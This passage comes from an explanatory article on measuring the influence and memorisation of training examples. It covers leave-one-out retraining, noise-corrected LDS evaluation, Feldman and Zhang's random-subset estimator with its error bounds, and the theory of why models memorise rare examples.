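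This number determines how many retrainings are needed. If enough full-data runs are available, the average of $R$ runs without the example has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{R}$ in the same units, so an influence of $\mu$ reaches two standard errors after $4/\mu^2$ runs, which is 4 runs for $\mu = 1$ and 400 for $\mu = 0.1$. But the distance between two equally wide bell curves can't describe a deletion that mainly changes the spread, like the second point in the regression task, or a rare, large gain like the one in the motivating case.

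Panda and colleagues avoid retraining by estimating $\mu$ within one training run. At each update, they compare the gradient of the test example with the gradients of batches with and without the data under study. They applied this to the language model Llama-3.1-8B to find training samples planted to steer its opinions. The method relies on several approximations. Successive updates are not independent, and the theorem that connects one update to the whole run gives only an upper limit on the total influence. The result is therefore an estimate that still needs to be checked against retraining.

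### A leave-one-out test with 2,550 runs

Researchers can now average over many seeds if the model and the dataset are small enough. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did so to check a form of influence functions compressed to save storage. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 sequences of text from Wikipedia. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 of the sequences at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that were each missing a different one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. They measured how each deletion changed the loss on 487 other blocks of text and averaged the changes over the seeds.

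For each block, they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of the 50 deletions. The average over the blocks was 0.40 for their own method and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same kind. Both 95% intervals are about 0.02 wide, but they come from resampling the blocks of text, so they leave out the uncertainty from testing only 50 deletions out of 1,024 and from the limited number of seeds. These correlations are modest, but averaged over hundreds of blocks they are clearly above zero, unlike the erratic results from one retraining per deletion. Whatever noise remains after 50 seeds pulls both averages towards zero, so the true agreement is probably somewhat better.

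Covering all 1,024 sequences this way would take 50 × 1,025 = 51,250 runs, and the dataset is tiny for a language model.

Li and colleagues used paired seeds to get more out of each run. Let the test loss have variance $s^2$ over seeds, both with and without the example, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two losses when the runs share a seed. The variance of their difference is

$$2s^2(1 - \rho)$$

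With unrelated seeds, $\rho$ is zero. If sharing a seed raises it to 0.9, the variance and the number of runs needed for a given precision both fall to a tenth. Sharing a seed helps because subtracting one run's result from the other removes the effect of a shared lucky or unlucky start.

This only works if the two runs stay alike. Li and colleagues gave them the same initial parameters and the same order of examples, switched off dropout (the random disabling of parts of the network during training) and made the hardware's arithmetic repeatable. They also left the batch that had contained the deleted sequence one short. Moving later sequences up to fill the gap would have changed every batch after it.

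In this test, the full-data model does not affect how the 50 deletions rank for a given block of text, because it shifts all their measured effects by the same amount. The pairing improves the ranking because the 50 models with deletions share a seed with each other.

Li and colleagues didn't measure how many runs the pairing saved. Pairing can't always be relied on, since K and Søgaard also started each pair of runs from the same initial parameters and still got scores that barely agreed from one initialisation to the next. Training can amplify a tiny change, such as one missing digit, until two runs with the same seed are almost as different as two runs with different seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reached a high correlation with unrelated seeds. Pairing can therefore save runs, but it estimates the same average effect as unpaired runs do.

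### Removing half the data at once

Most evaluators now test a few hundred random subsets, each usually containing half of the training data, instead of single deletions. They predict the output for each subset by summing the influence scores of its examples, then calculate the LDS, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. For example, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods using 400 retrainings of GPT-2. The scores ranged from 0.18, for a method that heavily compresses gradients to save storage, to 0.98, for one that differentiates through the entire training run.

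Half-data subsets are popular because they make the signal large. Suppose each example adds a fixed amount to the model's output, whichever other examples are present. The variance of the output over random halves is then $n/4$ times the variance of the individual amounts, or 12,500 times for 50,000 examples. The outputs from two random halves therefore typically differ by over 100 times as much as the outputs from two single deletions. The training noise stays about the same.

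Even so, the noise is considerable. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured it in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small image network on 300 random halves of the data with 40 seeds each, for a total of 12,000 runs. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI (pairs of questions and sentences) and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, with 8,000 runs each. The median ratio of the variance caused by the seed to the variance caused by the choice of subset was 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on QNLI and 0.39 on WikiText-2. On CIFAR-10, changing the seed therefore affected the output more than replacing one random half of the data with another.

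Noise of this kind makes every attribution method look worse than it is. If $\lambda$ is the noise-to-signal ratio and $R$ the number of seeds per subset, the measured correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, known as attenuation, in 1904. The formula holds for the Pearson correlation, and Vary and colleagues convert the result to a rank correlation by assuming that predictions and outputs jointly follow a normal distribution. The table shows the share of the true correlation that remains after averaging over 1, 5 or 20 seeds.

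| Task | Noise-to-signal ratio | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

Researchers commonly use five seeds. A method with a true correlation of 0.60 on both tasks would then score 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on QNLI, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it works better on text. Comparisons between methods on the same task are less affected, because the noise shrinks all their scores by the same factor.

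Training with more seeds per subset reduces this bias, but on a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less certain. Vary and colleagues avoid this trade-off by correcting for the noise. Two models trained on the same subset differ only because of their seeds, so the differences within such pairs give the noise variance. They subtract this from the total variance to get the signal variance, then use that to calculate the correlation that noiseless outputs would have given. By their error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with plain averaging but only four times as many with the correction.

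Two seeds per subset were enough to reproduce the usual five-seed score as accurately as plain averaging does, with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. A separate correction addresses a bias in rank correlations calculated from few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

### What the LDS leaves untested

The corrections reduce the computation needed to grade an attribution method, but they don't make the influence of any particular example less noisy. The ratio of 3.43 on CIFAR-10 is for random halves. If effects add up, the ratio for single deletions would be 12,500 times as large, or about 43,000. Each picture would then need about 43,000 runs to reduce the remaining noise to the size of the typical real difference between pictures. A picture with ten times the typical effect would need only a hundredth as many. This is a rough extrapolation,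 but it shows that a good LDS is far from a test of individual scores.

A method can also have a high LDS and be badly wrong about one example. A test picture's output might depend on 10,000 training pictures with an effect of 0.01 each, some positive and some negative, and on one rare picture with an effect of 0.3. Over random halves of the training set, the small effects together contribute 0.25 to the output's variance, and the rare picture contributes 0.0225. A method that gets all the small effects right but gives the rare picture a score of zero would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the true outputs, despite missing the only picture of interest to a study of memorisation.

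Adding up scores assumes, as Quirke and colleagues state, that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the LOO effects of its members. K and Søgaard illustrate a simple case where this fails. Two neighbouring points hold a decision boundary in place, and deleting either one leaves the boundary where it was, but deleting both moves it completely. Each point has an LOO influence of about zero, yet a quarter of all random halves of the training data lack both points and show the full effect of removing them. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A method could therefore reproduce LOO influence perfectly and still get a mediocre LDS, or get a good LDS while being wrong about LOO influence.

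Removing the examples that a method ranks highest tests the part of the ranking that people use. Li and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small with about 233,000 blocks of Wikipedia text. For each of ten test passages, they removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked blocks and retrained with three seeds, which took 480 runs for the two methods they compared. Removing the top 128 blocks, about one in 1,800, raised the passage's perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) by about 0.9 on average. Removing the bottom 128 lowered it by less than 0.1. A few seeds are enough here because the effect is large. However, the test doesn't show which of the 128 blocks mattered, and the difference between the two methods when 128 blocks were removed was too small to resolve.

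### From small networks to large language models

Whether any of these counts is practical depends on how long one run takes. If a small image network trains in ten seconds, the 1.25 million runs from the worst-case calculation take about 145 days on one machine, and 400 runs for an LDS take just over an hour. If a run takes a day, the 1.25 million runs take 3,400 years and the 400 runs take 13 months. Many machines can share the work, but the total computation stays the same.

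For large language models, even the LDS takes too much compute. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, describes LOO evaluation as computationally prohibitive. It adds that the LDS still requires hundreds of retrainings, which has been done for smaller language models but can't be extended much further. The benchmark instead scores methods on practical tasks, such as finding toxic examples in a training set. Li and colleagues also avoided retraining when they tested models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the finished model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and checked whether it then gave the test output a higher probability. This takes one update, while LOO influence takes thousands of full runs. But like the further training that Wei and colleagues propose, it measures the finished model's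 sensitivity to an example, not how much the example contributed.

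## How can models trained on random subsets measure every example at once?

A leave-one-out (LOO) run trains a model without one example, so it gives information about that example alone. Feldman and Zhang instead train each model on a random 70% of the data. On CIFAR-100, each model therefore trains on 35,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, and it can serve as a run "with" for each of those and a run "without" for each of the other 15,000.

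In the randomised trial analogy, LOO retraining tests one drug at a time. The subset method gives each patient a random 70% of 50,000 drugs, then compares the patients who took a given drug with those who did not. The other drugs also differ between patients, but at random, so they mostly add noise.

### Algorithm 1

Feldman and Zhang's Algorithm 1 takes a training set of $n$ examples, a test set, a training program, a subset size $m$ and a number of models $t$.

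1. Draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each with exactly $m$ examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each training example, split the models into those that saw it and those that did not. Calculate the share of each group that labels the example correctly, and subtract the second share from the first. The result is the example's estimated memorisation.
4. For each pair of a training example and a test example, use the same split but check the label of the test example. The result is the estimated influence.

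In symbols, the estimate for training example $z_i$ and any example $z = (x, y)$ is

$$\widehat{\text{infl}}_m(z_i, z) = \Pr_k\big[h_k(x) = y \mid i \in I_k\big] - \Pr_k\big[h_k(x) = y \mid i \notin I_k\big]$$

where $I_k$ is the $k$-th subset, $h_k$ is the model trained on it, and each probability is a fraction of the models in that group.

Nearly all the computation is in step 2. The later steps need only two yes-or-no tables, one showing which examples each subset contained and the other showing which examples each model labels correctly. For CIFAR-100, with its 10,000 test pictures, the tables yield 50,000 memorisation estimates and 500 million influence estimates. Adding a new test example requires only a prediction from each saved model, which Hammoudeh and Lowd count among the method's main strengths. Other researchers can also reuse the models. The work on *Datamodels* (2022), a paper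 on predicting a model's outputs from its training set, began with 5,000 models that Feldman and Zhang supplied.

### A case with four examples

Suppose a dataset has three ordinary photographs of bees, A, B and C, and one rare photograph, R, of a bee half hidden in a flower. Any one of the ordinary photographs is enough for a model to recognise ordinary bees. A model recognises a half-hidden bee only if it trained on R. There is no training noise, and the test set has one bee of each kind. Four examples form six subsets of two:

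| Training subset | Half-hidden test bee | Ordinary test bee |
|---|---|---|
| R, A | right | right |
| R, B | right | right |
| R, C | right | right |
| A, B | wrong | right |
| A, C | wrong | right |
| B, C | wrong | right |

All three models trained on R label the half-hidden bee correctly, and none of the other three do, so R's estimated influence is 1 − 0 = 1.

One of the three models trained on A is right about the half-hidden bee, compared with two of the three trained without it. The estimate for A is therefore 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, although adding A to a training set never changes the answer. B and C get the same score, because the subset size is fixed. A subset with A has room for only one of the other three photographs, while a subset without A has room for two, so it is more likely to include R. Algorithm 1 swaps A for another photograph, sometimes R, instead of just removing it.

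### Removal and replacement

The quantity that Feldman and Zhang set out to estimate involves no swap. Take a random set $I$ of $m - 1$ examples that excludes $z_i$, measure the effect of adding $z_i$ to it, and average over all such sets:

$$\text{infl}_m(z_i, z) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\big[\,p_{I \cup \{z_i\}}(z) - p_{I}(z)\,\big]$$

This is the downsampled influence, the average LOO influence over training sets of size $m$. With $m = 2$, the set $I$ is one photograph. Adding R to any of the other three corrects a wrong answer on the half-hidden bee, while adding A to any of the other three changes nothing. The true values are therefore 1 for R and 0 for A, B and C.

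Feldman and Zhang's proof that the method works uses a slightly different procedure from Algorithm 1. It trains half of the models on $m$ examples and the other half on $m - 1$. The runs with a given example come from the first half, and the runs without it come from the second. For the four photographs, the models without A train on R, B or C alone, and one of the three is right about the half-hidden bee. One of the three models trained on pairs that contain A is also right, so A's estimate becomes 0, as it should.

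In a remark after the proof, Feldman and Zhang explain that models trained on $m$ and $m - 1$ examples are "essentially identical" in practice. They therefore train only on subsets of size $m$ and use every model for both purposes, which halves the number of runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd make the same assumption for large datasets. *TRAK* (2023), which introduces a gradient-based attribution method, states that this assumption turns a difference between two averages into an average LOO influence.

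This shortcut makes the estimate too low by the average gain from adding one more random example, because the models without $z_i$ have one example too many. For the half-hidden bee, that gain is 1/3. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang's networks reached 72.3% accuracy with 35,000 pictures and about 76% with all 50,000, an average gain of roughly 0.0000025 per picture. The assumption is safe at this scale, since even a test picture that depends on a single training picture, like the half-hidden bee, would shift the other pictures' scores by only 1/49,999, or 0.00002.

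Because of the swap, each score is relative to an average example. Over all possible subsets, the influences of the whole training set on one test example sum to exactly zero, as 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3 do, so the total can't show how much the dataset as a whole helps.

Choosing each example independently removes the problem, because whether A is included then doesn't affect whether R is. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) sampled this way in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, where they trained 1,000 language models, each on a random selection of about half of 1,500 short texts. Subsets chosen this way differ slightly in size. For CIFAR-100 with a 70% chance of inclusion, they would average 35,000 pictures, with a standard deviation of about 100.

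### The error bound and its proof

Lemma 2.1 in Feldman and Zhang's paper limits the expected squared error of the estimate $\mu_i$ for every example $z_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{infl}_m(z_i, z) - \mu_i)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}, \qquad p = \min\left(\frac{m}{n},\, 1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

The proof starts by writing the target as the difference between two probabilities, which is possible because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. The first is the probability that a model is right when it trains on $z_i$ and $m - 1$ random other examples. The second is the probability that a model is right when it trains on only $m - 1$ random other examples.

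Adding $z_i$ to $m - 1$ random others gives the same distribution as drawing $m$ examples from the whole dataset and keeping the draw only if it contains $z_i$. One can therefore draw subsets without choosing an example first, then sort them by which examples they contain. This saves computation because the same draws serve every example. The same argument applies to the second probability, using draws of size $m - 1$ that exclude $z_i$.

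The last step is to check that each example has enough models trained with it and enough trained without it. Among the $t/2$ models of size $m$, about $mt/2n$ contain $z_i$. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count strays from its average, shows that the count falls below half of this with probability at most $e^{-mt/16n}$. Otherwise, the estimate averages at least $mt/4n$ independent outcomes. Each outcome is right or wrong and has a variance of at most 1/4, so the expected squared error is at most $n/mt$. If the count does fall short, the expected squared error is still at most 1/4. Repeating the calculation for the other half of the models and adding the results gives the bound.

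The size of the dataset matters only through the fraction $m/n$, so at the same fraction, a dataset ten times as large needs no more models for a given precision on each example, although each model takes longer to train. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a paper on assigning a value to each training example, analyses the same reuse for coin-flip subsets under the name "maximum sample reuse". Its theorems show that reuse reduces the number of models needed by a factor of $n$ compared with drawing separate subsets for each example.

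The limit of 1/4 on the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome covers every source of variation, including the seed and the other examples in the subset. The variance of a loss has no such limit. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports loss-based memorisation scores for a task of adding handwritten digits, using 100 models that each trained on 80% of 40,000 examples. For examples containing the rare digit 9, the scores had a mean of 2.41, a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38. On average, only 20 models trained without a given example, so a few very bad predictions could dominate its score. The mean is decent evidence that the models memorised these examples as a group, but the individual scores are less certain.

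### Precision and cost with 4,000 models

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, always with $m = 0.7n$. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 include a given example and 1,200 lack it. In the worst case, where every outcome has a variance of 1/4, the standard deviation of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4 \cdot 2800} + \frac{1}{4 \cdot 1200}} \approx 0.017$$

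The lemma gives 0.035, twice as much, because it allows for four times the variance. One factor of two comes from using each model in only one group, and the other from assuming only half the expected number of models.

LOO retraining would need 840 runs per example to reach a worst-case standard deviation of 0.017. For 50,000 examples, that is 42 million runs, more than 10,000 times the 4,000 models needed with random subsets. One of Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks, a ResNet-50, trained for 160 epochs of about a minute and a half each on a single graphics processor, or four hours in total. At that speed, 4,000 models take about a week on 100 processors, while 42 million take about 190 years. ImageNet needed much more computation. Each model took about 50 hours on eight processors, so 2,000 models took about 800,000 processor-hours and gave a worst-case standard deviation of 0.024.

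The error is usually smaller than this, because the outcome for most examples varies less than a coin toss. For the ordinary bee photograph from the first section, the standard deviation is 0.005, so its influence of 0.02 on itself is about four standard deviations from zero.

Meeus and colleagues tested how many models are needed. They divided their 1,000 models into equal batches, estimated every text's self-influence from each batch, and compared the results. The differences became negligible at 500 models per batch, although at that size there are only two batches to compare. Self-influence is also typically the largest effect in their data, so the much smaller influence of one text on another could take more models to estimate reliably.

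### Why each subset has 70% of the data

For a subset that contains a fraction $q$ of the data, the worst-case variance is

$$\frac{1}{4\,t\,q(1-q)}$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.5$, where the two groups are equally large. As $q$ grows, fewer models lack any given example. The table applies the formula to a dataset of 50,000 examples.

| Subset size | Models without a given example, out of 4,000 | Worst-case standard deviation | Models needed for 0.017 |
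|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 0.016 | 3,360 |
| 70% | 1,200 | 0.017 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 400 | 0.026 | 9,300 |
| 99% | 40 | 0.079 | 85,000 |
| 99.9% | 4 | 0.250 | 841,000 |
| All but one example | 0.08 | no usable estimate | 42 million |

The last row is LOO retraining, which is the extreme case of the same method.

Models trained on larger subsets are more like those trained on the full dataset, so the downsampled influence is generally closer to the true LOO influence. Feldman and Zhang write only that they chose 0.7 "to roughly balance" the two requirements. The choice is reasonable, because moving from 50% to 70% takes only 19% more models, while moving from 70% to 90% would more than double the number. Subsets of 80% would also have been manageable, at 5,250 models.

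Researchers with larger models have used smaller subsets, which give each run less data to process. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used 400 language models, each trained on a random 25% of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not.

### Searching five million pairs

To test whether memorising rare examples helps, Feldman and Zhang looked for single training pictures that strongly influence single test pictures. They considered only pairs from the same class, because a picture that helps others in its subpopulation shares their label. CIFAR-100 has 500 training and 100 test pictures in each of its 100 classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), which makes 100 × 500 × 100 = 5 million such pairs.

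As with direct LOO retraining, a search this large produces false positives. With a standard deviation of 0.017, an estimate exceeds 0.05 by chance about once in 530 tries, so a threshold of 0.05 would select up to 9,400 pairs even if no pair had any real influence. A threshold of about 0.09 would reduce the expected number of false pairs to one. The required threshold grows slowly with the number of pairs searched. For all 500 million pairs, including those from different classes, it would be only about 0.10. Similarly, in the theorems of *Data Banzhaf*, keeping the largest error among $n$ examples small multiplies the number of models needed by only about $\log n$.

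Feldman and Zhang nevertheless set the threshold at 0.15, because noise also lifts some pairs with a small real influence over any threshold, and there are many more of these than pairs with a large influence. Suppose that 5,000 pairs have a true influence of 0.12 and 500 have 0.18, and that the standard deviation is 0.024, the worst case for 2,000 models. A threshold of 0.15 then selects about 550 of the weaker pairs and 450 of the stronger ones. More than half of the selected pairs have a true influence below the threshold, and because of selection bias, the estimates for those pairs are all too high.

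They measured its effect by running the search twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 separate models each time. At a threshold of 0.15, the two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs on each list were also on the other. Agreement dropped clearly around a threshold of 0.1. They chose 0.15 because the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared pairs divided by the number of pairs on either list, was still about 0.7. The published search used 4,000 models, so its list should be more stable than either of these. Even so, a pair just above 0.15 is weak evidence, and the total number of pairs is more reliable than whether any one pair belongs on the list.

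The training picture also had to have an estimated memorisation of at least 0.25. Selection bias matters much less for this threshold because each training picture has only one memorisation estimate, for a total of 50,000.

All the estimates come from the same models, so their errors are correlated. *Datamodels* describes the mechanism for its own method, which shares models in the same way. A model that does unusually well on one picture of a dog is likely to do well on others too. If the models that saw a certain training picture happen to do well on dogs, that picture will seem to help with many test pictures of dogs at once. False pairs can therefore come in clusters, so several similar pairs don't independently confirm each other. Selecting the pairs with one batch of models and estimating their influence with another removes the selection bias but leaves fewer models for each step.

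### Why large groups are out of reach

The same models can in principle measure the influence of a group of examples, by comparing models that saw the whole group with models that saw none of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the share of such models shrinks geometrically with the size of the group. For 4,000 models and 70% subsets, the expected numbers are:

| Group size | Models with the whole group | Models with none of it |
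|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,960 | 360 |
| 3 | 1,372 | 108 |
| 5 | 672 | 10 |
| 7 | 329 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 113 | 0.02 |

The method works for pairs and triples of examples, but for a group of seven, on average fewer than one model leaves out all seven. Smaller subsets help only a little. With 50% subsets, about four models in 4,000 would leave out all of a group of ten.

Adding up the members' scores doesn't measure the influence of the group, because the scores leave out the joint effect of examples that can replace each other. In the case with four photographs, A, B and C each had an influence of zero on the ordinary test bee, but removing all three would make the model get that bee wrong.

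Noise also accumulates when scores are summed over large groups, so scores accurate enough to pick out one strong pair can be nearly useless when thousands are added together. If one sums the scores of all the examples in a random subset to predict a model's output, the noise in the sum has about $n/t$ times the variance of the output, or 12.5 times for CIFAR-100 with 4,000 models. The noise variance drops below the output's variance only when there are more models than training examples, and the method was meant to avoid that many runs. *Datamodels* reports that, on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between such sums and whether a model was right was 0.028 with 25,000 models and 0.053 with 100,000. Part of the weakness comes from the right-or-wrong outcome, which hides how close each decision was. With the margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the best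 wrong one, the correlation was 0.213 with 100,000 models.

Measuring group influence by retraining is feasible when there are only a few groups. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, divides the training data into groups such as classes or artistic styles and defines each group's influence by retraining without that group. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that takes ten retrainings and one run on the full data, plus any repeats to average out training noise. One could also apply Algorithm 1 to groups, including or leaving out each one whole. Either way, the researcher has to choose the groups before training, whereas random subsets of single examples don't require deciding in advance which of the 50,000 pictures might matter.

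## Why might a model have to memorise rare examples?

Feldman argues that to be accurate on long-tailed data, a learner must memorise the labels of singletons, because it can't know how common their subpopulations are. A singleton is the only training example of its subpopulation.

### Useful groups and outliers

Suppose that all members of a subpopulation, or group, share a label, and that the learner can't predict this label before seeing a member.

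In a training set of $n$ examples, a group with a frequency of $1/n$ appears once on average. Learning its label from that one example corrects the model's answer on a fraction $1/n$ of future examples. A much rarer group, with a frequency of $0.01/n$, can also appear once by chance, but learning its label corrects only a hundredth as many answers.

A group with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, which is about 37% for the useful group and 1% for the outlier. If there are equally many groups of each kind, a singleton comes from a useful group 0.37/(0.37 + 0.01) = 97% of the time. With 100 times as many outlier groups, the figure drops to 27%. The expected frequency of the singleton's group is then

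$$0.27 \cdot \frac{1}{n} + 0.73 \cdot \frac{0.01}{n} \approx \frac{0.28}{n}$$

so a singleton is still worth more than a quarter as much as a useful one, although it is probably an outlier.

With $n$ = 10,000, this case could have 5,000 useful groups and 500,000 outlier groups, with each kind supplying half of the data. A typical training set would contain about 1,840 singletons from useful groups and 4,950 from outlier groups. Getting all of these groups wrong would add 18.9 percentage points to the test error, 18.4 of them from the useful groups. If someone marked the outliers, the learner could ignore their labels and add only half a point to the error, but without the marks its best option is to memorise all 6,790 singletons.

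### The cost of an unfitted singleton

A learner fits a training example if the finished model gives it its training label. Feldman's main inequality relates the test error of a learner $\mathcal{A}$ to the singletons it doesn't fit:

$$\text{err}(\mathcal{A}) \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of singletons that } \mathcal{A} \text{ does not fit}\big]$$

The error is an average over the possible frequencies, labels and training sets. The term opt is the lowest error that any learner could reach with $n$ examples. It is usually above zero, because some groups never appear in the training set. The coefficient $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a group that appeared exactly once:

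$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

$\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. The denominator is the probability that the group appears exactly once, apart from a factor of $n$ that cancels. The numerator has an extra factor of $\alpha$, the probability that the next test example comes from the same group. For the mixture with 100 times as many outlier groups, the formula gives the $0.28/n$ calculated above.

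In the model behind the inequality, each group's frequency is drawn independently from a list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. Given the training set, the expected error is a sum over groups. Each group contributes the probability that the learner gets it wrong, multiplied by its expected frequency. With correct labels, the best learner makes no mistakes on groups it has seen and picks the most probable label for the rest. Every mistake on a singleton therefore adds its group's expected frequency to the error. The full theorem includes similar terms for groups that appeared two or more times.

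The proof contains an error, which Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026) corrected in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*. The proof uses $\tau_1$ for every singleton, regardless of the rest of the training set. But the frequencies must add up to 1, so a group's expected frequency also depends on the counts of the other groups. Suppose there are three groups, and a coin toss for each decides whether its frequency before rescaling is large or almost zero. With three training examples, $\tau_1$ is 0.41. If each group appears once and a learner gets all three wrong, the inequality implies an error of at least 3 × 0.41 = 1.23, which is impossible. By symmetry, each group's expected frequency given that training set is 1/3.

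The corrected coefficients depend on the counts of all the groups, and $\tau_1$ is a weighted average of these coefficients. The original inequality therefore gives the right average excess error for a learner that fails on singletons equally often in every training set. It can overstate the excess error if the failures are concentrated in training sets where failing on a singleton adds less error than usual. Assylbekov and Takhanov show that the overstatement can grow exponentially, so no constant factor can correct the bound. In their examples, however, the problematic training sets become rare, and both the claimed and the actual excess error shrink to zero. The reason for memorising singletons still holds after the theorem is corrected.

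### A long tail of 50,000 groups

In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data, the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. For 50,000 groups and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples are singletons, each the only example from its group. Each singleton the learner doesn't fit adds about $0.47/n$ to the error, while the rarest group has a frequency of only $0.09/n$.

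Singleton groups make up 8% of future examples (17% × 0.47). With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these groups is wrong nine times out of ten, so its error is about 7 percentage points higher than the best learner's. The best learner's error is about 15%, because it can only guess the labels of groups missing from the training set, which make up another 17% of future examples. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so the difference between the two learners is 4 points.

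Fitting many of the memorised labels brings little benefit. By the same formulas, groups with frequencies below $0.2/n$ account for about 37% of the singletons but only 11% of the benefit of fitting them.

Feldman also calculates the cost of capping every example's memorisation at 0.5, for ten classes and Zipf frequencies:

| Groups | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Error added by the cap |
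|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The cap reduces accuracy more when there are fewer examples per group. If a dataset combines the populations in the first two rows, the smaller population loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one under the same cap.

Differential privacy, a guarantee that no single example changes the trained model much, imposes such a cap. In earlier results that Feldman quotes, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. The theory predicts such losses, but private training also adds noise, which can hurt accuracy on common examples too.

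### From fitting to memorising

The inequality is about fitting labels. Fitting a label requires memorisation only when the rest of the data doesn't reveal it, as the definition of memorisation shows when rearranged:

$$p_D(z_i) = p_{D \setminus z_i}(z_i) + \text{mem}(z_i)$$

If a learner can only guess among ten classes without the example, it gets the label right 10% of the time and needs a memorisation of 0.9 to fit it every time. If similar groups already let it predict the label 95% of the time, it needs only 0.05. A rare bee that looks much like common bees therefore needs little memorisation, even if it is the only one of its kind in the data. A simple rule that explains all the labels reduces the memorisation needed only if the training program can find it in practice.

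The comparison with cross-validation in the first section showed that average memorisation is training accuracy minus cross-validated accuracy. Averaged over randomly drawn training sets, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{mem}(z_i)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{training accuracy}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{test accuracy with } n-1 \text{ examples}\big]$$

Each left-out example comes from the same distribution as the others, so it serves as an ordinary test example. Training on $n-1$ examples instead of $n$ makes almost no difference to test accuracy, so the right-hand side is in effect the generalisation gap. (The lemma in Feldman's paper has the sign reversed.)

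The Zipf example with ten classes agrees with this. The best learner memorises each singleton with a score of 0.9. It doesn't need to memorise the other examples, because deleting one leaves another from its group. Singletons are 17% of the examples, so average memorisation is 17% × 0.9, or about 15%. Training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 85%, so the gap between them is also 15%.

The identity holds for every learner and every data distribution, so a large gap between training and test error is evidence that a model memorised, but not that memorising was useful. In an experiment that Feldman cites, a standard network trained on ImageNet with completely random labels had a training error of 9% and a test error of 99.9%. Its average memorisation was therefore about 0.91, and none of this memorisation helped it label new pictures.

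### Photographs that never repeat

So far, we have treated a singleton's group as a single point that can turn up again, but exactly the same photograph almost never does. We could add to a trained network a list of exceptions that gives every training picture a wrong label. The network would then fit none of its training data, but its test accuracy would barely change.

To rule out such cases, Feldman assumes coupling, which means that what a model predicts for a training example carries over to the rest of its group. Coupling is measured by comparing the distribution of predictions on the training example, over the randomness of training, with the distribution on random members of its group. If the total variation distance between them (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is at most $1 - \lambda_1$ for singletons, the guaranteed loss from each unfitted singleton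 is $\lambda_1 \tau_1$ instead of $\tau_1$. Nothing changes when $\lambda_1 = 1$, but when $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ the guaranteed loss of 7 points in the Zipf example falls to about 3.5. When $\lambda_1 = 0$, as for the network with the list of exceptions, the inequality gives no reason to fit anything.

Coupling is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If members of a group are closer to each other than to members of any other group, one training example determines the label for its whole group, and $\lambda_1 = 1$. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that keep a wide margin between classes, if the data has many dimensions and the groups point in nearly perpendicular directions.

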